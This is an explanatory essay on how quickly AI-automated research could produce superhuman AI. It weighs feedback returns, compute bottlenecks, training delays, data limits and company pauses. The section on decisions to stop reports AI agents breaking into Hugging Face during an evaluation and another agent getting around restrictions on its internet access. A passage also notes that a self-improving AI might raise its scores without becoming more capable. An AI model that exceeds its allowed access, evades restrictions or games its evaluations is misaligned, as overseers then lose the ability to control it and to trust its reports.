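The law of motion treats software as improving continuously, so that every small gain helps at once with the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and works out how it changes the result. (He uses *r* for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

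Suppose that the first generation takes 12 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the last. The times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 weeks and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into 24 weeks. But if no generation can take less than two weeks, only four fit. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Larger gains in each generation can't make up for a minimum time, but even modest gains are enough if they don't level off and the generation times shrink fast enough.

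Progress can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. For example, each AI researcher might become slightly more productive as more are added, because they share discoveries. If each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, growth keeps speeding up but does not become infinite at any date.

Ord considers it very unlikely that developers could shrink generation times to nearly zero. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI shortens them, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off. The two-stage scenario doesn't need a singularity, but a minimum generation time still limits it. With a minimum of two weeks, only three generations fit into a six-week acceleration phase. To cross a three-year gap, each generation would have to deliver a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

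Ord also warns that an *r* above 1 over a limited period is evidence for an explosion but doesn't prove that one will happen. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, progress would be accelerating, but it could continue in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity. He suggests also tracking how the returns change and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

The choice of scale makes measurement harder still. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have grown exponentially. In the law of motion, *S* is measured by the amount of research labour the software supplies. This avoids an arbitrary choice of scale, but research labour is difficult to measure.

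### Running out of easy gains

The strongest reason to doubt that *r* stays constant is that researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

Fixed hardware could make the remaining gains harder to find. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that had not been worth trying at a smaller scale. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that much past progress may have come from such methods. Without more chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and *r* might fall well below its historical value.

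They agree that *r* must eventually reach zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. But they see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. People were the first species on Earth capable of science, which doesn't make them the most intelligent one possible. The first AI able to automate research will probably also take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so better learning methods could still reduce that computation a great deal. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits.

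Progress stops accelerating when *r* falls below 1, which could happen long before software comes near any physical limit. The sooner AI takes over research, the fewer easy gains people will have used up, and the more likely *r* is to be above 1 when the feedback begins.

Suppose that *r* starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of software. Progress then accelerates for eight doublings, which is the software part of a three-year gap. Even with no penalty for parallel work, software would be improving only about 2.7 times as fast after those eight doublings as when the feedback began, compared with about 4.9 times as fast if *r* had stayed at 1.4. With returns this close to 1, most of the speed needed to cross a three-year gap in six weeks would have to be present when the feedback began.

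## What it would take for the gain to happen in weeks

An *r* above 1 makes each doubling of software shorter than the last, but it doesn't determine how long the first one takes. Suppose *r* is 2 and researchers can work in parallel without getting in each other's way. Ten doublings then take more than three years if the first takes a year, but just over three weeks if the first takes a week.

The length of the acceleration phase therefore depends on *r*, how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how many doublings separate near-human from superhuman systems, and how close software is to its limits.

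### Ten doublings in six weeks

Ten doublings multiply software efficiency by 1,024. With a constant *r* and no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, all ten take the same time, so the first can take at most 0.6 weeks if they are to fit into six weeks. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before and all ten take 5.79 times as long as the first, so the first can take at most 1.04 weeks. If *r* is 2, those multiples fall to about 0.71 and 3.31, and the first doubling can take at most 1.8 weeks.

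The speed-up this requires depends on how fast software was improving before. Efficiency had been doubling every 20.1 weeks if it was growing sixfold a year, or every 32.8 weeks if it was growing threefold. The initial speed-up is this earlier doubling time divided by the length of the first doubling.

| *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Initial speed-up after sixfold yearly growth | Initial speed-up after threefold yearly growth |
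|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 weeks | 4 days | 34 | 55 |
| 1.25 | 1.04 weeks | 2 days | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.8 weeks | 13 hours | 11 | 18 |

With a higher *r*, software progress can start more slowly but has to be faster by the end. When *r* is 2, the first three doublings take four of the six weeks. By the tenth doubling, software is improving about 250 times as fast as it did when it grew sixfold a year.

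### How fast software has been improving

Sixfold growth corresponds to the doubling time of roughly 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use, but most estimates are lower. Tadepalli gathers four.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, leaving out cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
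| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| The part of language-model gains that does not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | |

Pooling the estimates gives about 2.5 times a year, which is closer to the threefold column than to the sixfold one. The first estimate is the most relevant to how many AI researchers a developer can run, but it covers only a few models between April 2024 and November 2025.

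The last estimate is far below the others. It comes from retraining old designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the differences to the largest training runs. This accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over 11 years, of which changes that work better at larger scale contributed 2,700-fold. The other changes contributed about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If software had been improving that slowly, ten doublings in six weeks would need an initial speed-up of more than 600 when *r* is 1. That is probably too pessimistic for a developer that already has a huge number of chips, since it could still discover methods that work well at that scale.

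### The jump in speed when AI takes over research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They start from AI that fully automates AI research and has the same effect as replacing each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They need to specify the amount because full automation could mean one AI per researcher or a million.

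They compared several ways of estimating what 900 times the labour would do.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers about the total effect | 10 |
| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Asking AI researchers how much less computing per person would slow them down | 21 |
| A simple economic model | 15 |
| Adding up specific gains, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments | 5 to 417 |

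The five researchers' answers to the first question ranged from 2 to 20 and averaged 5 for AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden doubled that average because they credit software with half of recent progress. In the economic model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8 because of the penalty for parallel work. The last row's range is wide because the low figure is for AI that matches the best human programmers, while the high figure is for AI that also matches the best researchers.

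The median of 8 is lower than most of these results and lower than every initial speed-up in the six-week example, although doublings are counted differently there. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 partly because weaker AI systems would already have accelerated research and used up some of the easy improvements.

In their units, as in the law of motion, a doubling of software is equivalent to having twice as many copies. They take Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten it to six to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because a better-trained AI is also more capable, which they consider worth more than a second copy. With a three-month doubling time, ten doublings in six weeks require an initial speed-up of only 22, 13 or 7 for the same three values of *r*. But ten of these doublings equal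 just 30 months of past software progress, or 15 months of overall AI progress.

### How far software can improve

Even a very large speed-up would end once software approached its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away those limits are by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. If training the first AI that automates research takes 10²⁸ operations, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they estimate that the limits are two to six orders of magnitude away.

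They then estimate how much more efficient than human learning a machine could be.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 times |
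| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the largest upper estimate. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, counting one a second. A common rule for training language models is to use about 20 data points per connection. If the same rule applied to brains, people would be severely undertrained because they don't live long enough to take in the data they would need.

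Multiplying the seven rows gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top to 10, since 14 seems extreme and some gains may overlap. Together with the gap between AI and human learning, this leaves software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits. They acknowledge much of this is guesswork. The largest historical gain they found was a hundredfold improvement in three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2. On this evidence, the limit could be well outside their range in either direction.

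Distant limits make a gain within weeks more plausible because they keep *r* high for longer. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at the limit. Suppose that *r* starts at 2 and software becomes a thousand times more efficient. If the limit is six orders of magnitude above the starting point, *r* has fallen to 1 and progress has stopped accelerating, whereas with a limit 16 orders of magnitude above it, *r* is still about 1.6.

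### What the simulations imply for weeks

Davidson and Houlden's simulation has only a few steps:

1. Divide the recent software doubling time, three months, by the initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
2. Double the software and add the time this took.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
4. Reduce *r* by a fixed amount, so that it will reach zero at the limits of software.
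5. Repeat with the new doubling time and the new *r*.

The exponent *p* takes the place of λ in the six-week example. It accounts for duplicated work and for the fixed amount of computing available for experiments. Its median is 0.3, so progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually than it would if *p* were 1. The range for *r* is the one already given, 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The simulation ran many times with different inputs. The results compare software progress after automation with the recent pace of all AI progress, so three years of overall AI progress equals six years of software progress alone, or 24 doublings.

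| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden expect dramatic progress, but not the explosion in days or weeks that some earlier writers considered plausible. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. At 3 times the earlier pace, one year would bring about as much progress as the three years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or the three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model.

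They don't report results for any period shorter than four months. The chance of three years' progress in six weeks must be below their 40% for four months, because any run that met the shorter deadline would also meet the longer one. With their inputs, a six-week run would have to complete 24 doublings in an average of 1.75 days each, which is 52 times as fast as software has been improving. Since the initial speed-up is never more than 32, the roughly 42% of runs in which *r* starts at or below 1 can't reach that pace.

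The remaining runs have to accelerate. If *p* is 0.3 and *r* stays constant, fitting three years of progress into the first six weeks requires an initial speed-up of about 34-fold when *r* is 1.25, 20-fold when it is 2, and 15-fold when it is 3.6, the top of the range. The required speed-up is higher in practice because *r* falls as software improves. With every input at its median, *r* reaches 1 after less than two years' worth of progress, so the pace never rises far above its starting point.

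A burst lasting weeks could still come at the end of a phase lasting months. If the initial speed-up is 8 and *r* stays at 2.5, the 24 doublings take 13 weeks, but the last ten take 12 days. Davidson and Houlden's percentages include such bursts because they are based on the fastest period in each run, wherever it falls. A forecaster who expects "weeks" needs to specify whether those weeks begin when AI takes over research or after months of acceleration.

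In Davidson and Houlden's model, a slow first stage doesn't guarantee a slow second one. They also tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rose from about 17% to 32%, and into four months from 12% to 24%. Because this version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raised the median *r* to 1.7 and moved the limits further away. They think these changes, more than the gradual build-up, made the explosion larger.

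### More copies, faster thinking or better thinking

A developer can use software gains to run more copies of an AI, make each copy think faster or train a more capable one. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he describes as more speculative than his usual writing, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that each tenfold gain in effective compute might allow 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that is already the best, a tenfold improvement means a further gain as large as the one from tenth best to best.

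| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Thinking speed | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.25 times | 20 times |
| 1,000 times | 27 times | 2 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 million times | about 730 times | 3.8 times | 64 million times |

Greenblatt guesses that a developer that had just automated AI research could run 20,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI scientist. After a million-fold gain, it could run about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, all far better than any person. Using his conversion, Davidson and Houlden describe a similar result, in which each AI's lead over the top human expert is about three times the top expert's lead over a typical expert.

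Greenblatt thinks rank probably understates progress beyond the human range, so he also measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how spread out people's scores are. In a profession of two million, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. He estimates that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds around 1.2 standard deviations. If AI starts half a standard deviation below the best human AI researcher, a thousandfold gain puts it about 3 standard deviations above that researcher, and a millionfold gain puts it between 6 and 7 above.

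The evidence for the 1.2 figure comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The difference was 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test but only 0.5 on the SAT. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. Comparisons with human brain size suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold gain, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. All of these estimates depend on tests that people can also take, so they are weak evidence about abilities far above the best human's.

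Greenblatt's median forecast is a million-fold gain in the first year after AI takes over research. At a steady rate, that is only about fivefold every six weeks. His forecast is faster than Davidson and Houlden's central case, but it still spreads most of the change over months.

### Why a thousandfold gain may not be enough

If developers used a thousandfold gain only to run more copies, Redwood Research's starting workforce would grow from the equivalent of a million researchers to the equivalent of a billion. No copy would be better than the tenth-best human scientist. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, so they still couldn't do any task that the original couldn't.

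Tadepalli's model can be used to calculate how much those missing tasks matter. Suppose AI supplies as much research labour as the human staff, and developers then make it 1,000 times more efficient without enabling it to do any new tasks. The table gives total research output as a multiple of what the staff could produce alone, using his central estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another.

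| Share of research tasks AI can do | Before the gain | After the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 2 | about 207 |
| 99% | 2 | about 960 |

At 50% automation, a thousandfold gain in efficiency less than triples research output, but the increase would be far larger for a near-human system that leaves few tasks only people can do. Further progress may also reduce the number of those tasks. If efficiency and capability keep improving in the proportions Tadepalli estimates from past data, the share of tasks that only people can do would shrink several thousandfold while efficiency rises a thousandfold. But that estimate depends heavily on how quickly AI has learned to complete longer software tasks, and other parts of research may not follow the same trend.

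An AI that can do every research task is not necessarily superhuman. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable, so a gain in his "efficiency" could mean a more brilliant experiment or a thousand ordinary ones. His model leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is better than any person at choosing what to study. It therefore understates what better AI could achieve if good judgement about what to study is worth more than any number of ordinary experiments. But if that judgement improves slowly, a thousandfold gain could produce an enormous number of competent papers without producing a superhuman researcher.

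Better thinking may also help less in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers seem to get much more out of the same computing power than typical ones, which suggests that the benefits of greater ability don't run out just above the human range. Greenblatt accepts that they could still run out a little beyond that, and that in some fields an AI six standard deviations above the best person might not perform much better.

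The scenario AI 2027 sets a more exact threshold, a superintelligent AI researcher whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over the median researcher at a leading AI company. Using Greenblatt's conversion, Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that this requires a million times the effective compute of the AI that first automates research, or about 20 doublings instead of 10. If effective compute was growing sixfold a year beforehand and parallel work carries no penalty, fitting those doublings into six weeks would take an initial speed-up of 67 when *r* is 1, 24 when it is 1.25 and 11 when it is 2. With *p* at 0.3, the last two figures rise to 46 and 30.

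## What could stretch weeks into months or years

An initial speed-up of 30-fold or more would require chips for experiments, time to train new systems and a way to test whether ideas work outside the computer, as well as a huge supply of automated thinking. The automated researchers would have to handle even the tasks that are hardest for AI, and the company running them would have to let them continue.

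### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training systems, many of them small, and comparing the results. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour multiplies while the stock of chips for these experiments stays the same. How much this slows progress depends on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If they are complements, like nuts and bolts, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without more chips.

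Economists cover both cases, and everything in between, with the constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. The two are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

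Suppose that research labour and chips have equal weight, and that automation gives a company 900 times as much labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, but no more chips.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | none |
| 2.58 | about 300 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour can't raise research effort past a certain ceiling. Even if progress rose in proportion to effort, a gap that would take three years to close at the original level of effort would take almost ten weeks with a ceiling of 16 times that level, and a year and a half with a ceiling of twice that level.

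*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing, and got an elasticity of 2.58. When they replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

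The two results conflict because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. As the price of computing fell relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that wages took a shrinking share of their research spending. That is how companies behave when they can substitute computing for labor. But their models were growing, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

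Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on changes in that number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing.

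The choice between the two versions matters a lot for the software loop. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then even a fixed staff of human researchers would have set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. There is also a historical argument that computing and researchers are not strong complements. Computing per AI researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were hard to substitute for each other, one should have become a severe bottleneck by now.

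Both replies are weaker if experiments have to be near the frontier. Computing per researcher has soared, but so has the size of the largest models. An algorithm that makes every training run more efficient also makes the largest run more powerful, so Whitfill and Wu calculate that it doesn't change how many full-size experiments researchers can run. The disagreement then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. A constant advantage doesn't alter the conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep loosening the limit on experiments.

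Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, argue that existing data aren't enough to settle this. They start from the middle case, an elasticity of 1, in which a shortage of chips slows progress without capping it. In that case, *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. They put computing's share at about two thirds, which leaves a third for labour. This reduces their central estimates, as Tadepalli lists them, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson made a similar adjustment but only halved their figures, which left much of their range above 1.

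With *r* at 0.63, a phase of weeks is not possible. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 and median exponent of 0.3 for extra labour, the 24 software doublings that they equate with three years of AI progress would take a little over four years on fixed chips. If *r* stayed at their median of 1.2, the same doublings would take about six months.

Ho and Whitfill's inputs could be wrong in either direction. Counting only the staff and computing of AI companies leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true *r* may be higher. They would rather give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group discovers, and test whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones. Testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper approach, which is to ask managers at AI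 companies to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Some good ideas may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if the developer has enough computing power for training to use them. With a fixed number of chips, capability would then level off no matter how many algorithms AI discovered. But developers may have favoured methods that suit very large training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If they stopped getting more, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

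### Waiting for training runs

A three-month training run lasts twice as long as the whole acceleration phase in the six-week example. But developers can already improve a finished system by fine-tuning it, prompting it better, letting it compute for longer before answering, or connecting copies of it to one another and to other software. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations like these often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. A thousandfold gain would take between four and five innovations of the fivefold kind, and they would all have to help with AI research and have benefits that multiply instead of overlapping.

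AI systems can also leave behind software tools, proofs, papers and notes that save later systems from repeating the work. Other copies can start using these at once by retrieving them as they work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, compares this with human culture, which made people far more capable without any comparable change in their genes. The analogy suggests that AI could progress quickly between training runs, but human culture took much longer than six weeks to have this effect.

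Reusing an old base model instead of training a new one from scratch may save less time than it used to. According to the same survey, the stages after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing as the initial training, or more. A developer that skips the initial training could still wait a long time for these later stages.

Eth and Davidson's main answer is that training runs can get shorter. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, a developer can train the same system in a quarter of the time, or train the next system with twice the effective compute in half the time. If every generation brings another fourfold gain and the developer takes the second option, each run takes half as long as the last. Starting with a 12-week run, total training time then approaches 24 weeks, as in the earlier example.

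The series fits into six weeks only if the first run takes no more than three. A developer could shorten the run that much immediately by cutting its total compute to a quarter. That would give up two doublings of effective compute, or about nine months of software progress at the rate Chan and colleagues use. Retraining therefore doesn't rule out a phase that lasts only weeks, but the developer would have to start with a weaker system than its chips could produce, or already have found much faster ways to train.

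### The slowest necessary task

Suppose that a research cycle, from an idea to a tested result, takes ten days, and that two of those days can't be shortened, perhaps because an experiment has to finish or a person has to approve the next one. If AI does the other eight days' work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 2.8 days, which is a speed-up of 3.6 times. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes just over two days, a speed-up of 4.8 times. However fast the AI works, the speed-up stays below five times because the cycle can't take less than two days.

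This is the 1/(1 − *f*) formula with *f* at 80%. Three years of progress would take at least 31 weeks, and one year's worth would take more than ten. Fitting three years of progress into six weeks would require the part that can't be shortened to be less than 4% of the original ten-day cycle, or about nine hours.

Economists have made the same argument about growth in general. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasised that slow progress in essential tasks limits overall growth, even when other tasks improve rapidly. Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research.

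Unlike a fixed chain of steps, research could accomplish more in each cycle, even if the cycle couldn't go any faster. An AI that chose much better experiments, or analysed their results more thoroughly, might learn five times as much from each one. Combined with a nearly fivefold faster cycle, that would bring the total speed-up close to the factor of 26 that a three-year gap requires.

Tadepalli's model allows for this kind of compensation through an elasticity between research tasks, which is separate from the one between labour and computing. If people still have to do 20% of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, the maximum speed-up depends on that elasticity:

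- 5 times if extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another (an elasticity of 0).
- About 62 times at his central estimate of 0.61.
- Almost 13,000 times at 0.83, the top of his range.

Because the figures vary that much, a forecaster can learn very little from the size of the weak link without also knowing the elasticity. Nobody has measured the elasticity well for AI research, so Tadepalli took his central value from an existing model of AI and the economy. The larger figures also depend on people moving from automated tasks to the ones AI can't do. Extra people can often speed up a task by sharing the work, but they don't shorten the wait for an experiment.

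AI could also take over the weak links. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI can do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. Two doublings would cut a human share of 20% to just over 3%. At the recent pace of four to seven months per doubling, this would take between eight months and a little over a year. With the least favourable value in his range, each doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work, and getting below 4% takes five doublings. He also attributes only about 46% of past growth in task length to software and the rest to more computing, which couldn't be added within weeks.

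If the bottleneck is within the AI system itself, a fast phase could start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, training requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each initially uses half the compute, making one a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Other gains have a natural limit. If low-level code already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, improving the code can at most double its performance.

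A forecaster who saw several weeks of such a spurt might conclude that the acceleration phase had begun. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished system run faster. Testing a new architecture, the basic design of an AI system, takes many more.

### Skills that are hard to check

Coding and mathematics suit AI training because a computer can check much of the work. A developer can have AI write many maths problems, keep the answers that pass the check and train the next system on them. In reinforcement learning, AI similarly practises in an artificial environment that awards points for good results. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of such training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

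Good judgement about which research to pursue is much harder to score. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Some of it is in the heads of experienced staff, and some depends on studies nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail. He thinks delays like these could add several years to a takeoff.

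People who build training environments have run into a smaller version of this problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach AI to resist hidden malicious instructions, and the supply of these experts is limited. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so money alone hasn't removed the shortage.

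Davidson replies that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If automated researchers found a similarly efficient method, they could use it in law, medicine and other fields, with a little real-world data to confirm that it worked. Reed doubts that they would find one quickly, because inventing a new way of learning is the sort of research he expects them to be worse at.

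It's unclear how much past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a researcher who argues that most of it did, but also a study suggesting that most new algorithms make better use of existing data. If the researcher is right, an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would also need a rapid supply of better data. AI might be able to produce some of it, especially by designing training environments.

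AI also gets harder to evaluate as it improves. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "evaluation problem": nobody yet has a fast, general way to measure intelligence beyond the human range. An AI that improves itself needs a way to determine which of two versions is better. If neither people nor automatic tests can provide one, it might improve its scores without becoming more capable. The survey describes this as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

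The delay before feedback arrives matters as much as the amount of data when a phase lasts only weeks. A chip design that takes months to manufacture, or a business strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail, provides no final result within six weeks. AI could practise on simulations, but only if someone already understood the real process well enough to simulate it.

The software loop could keep running even if AI's broader abilities lagged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development. AI might become extremely good at programming, mathematics and making AI more efficient while its judgement in messier work improved slowly. It would not yet be superhuman at every kind of work, so the acceleration phase would be incomplete. That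 phase could still finish quickly if the narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new skills from very little data, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

### A decision to stop

AI companies have already interrupted their own work, but forecasts of an explosion usually describe what would happen if nobody intervened. Eth and Davidson, for example, explicitly assume that AI companies pursue their short-term interests and that social factors don't slow them down.

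In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments.

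OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. Automated AI research consists largely of systems using tools to write code and run experiments, so a pause that broad would stop the feedback loop while it lasted.

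A two-week pause would lengthen a six-week phase by a third, though it would hardly matter in a forecast that covers a decade. It could also give people time to find problems that justify a longer pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to control its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, then coordination between companies, then global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it, but neither promise limits how fast the companies can develop AI.

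Competition makes it harder to slow down. A company that stops may lose its lead to a rival that continues, and *From AGI to ASI* warns that economic pressure and international rivalry could override attempts to slow down, particularly without effective global oversight. The closer a company believed it was to superhuman AI, the more it would fear a rival getting there first, although it would also have more reason to worry about its own systems.

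Public opposition works too slowly to interrupt a phase that lasts weeks, but it could limit the computing power available when one begins. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelling a data centre doesn't affect chips that are already running, but it means fewer chips a few years later, and so fewer automated researchers and experiments when the feedback starts.

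Stopping in time also depends on noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but it took the company until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the earlier example of ten doublings in six weeks with *r* at 2, more than half of the doublings happen in the final week.

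## What decides whether the path looks continuous

With so many doublings packed into one week, people outside an AI company might see nothing between a near-human system and a superhuman one. That could happen even if capability never jumped. Arguments about whether takeoff will be "continuous" tend to mix up three questions:

- Does capability jump, rising far above the earlier trend in a single step?
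- Does the slope change suddenly, so that progress is much faster this month than it was last month?
- Do people see intermediate systems early enough to respond?

AI progress can be continuous and still be too fast for people to react to, as Davidson argues in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post for Planned Obsolescence. He was answering Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who had taken comfort from the fairly predictable improvement between one GPT model and the next. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and didn't particularly expect that to change, but he thought it would go much faster once AI could do the research.

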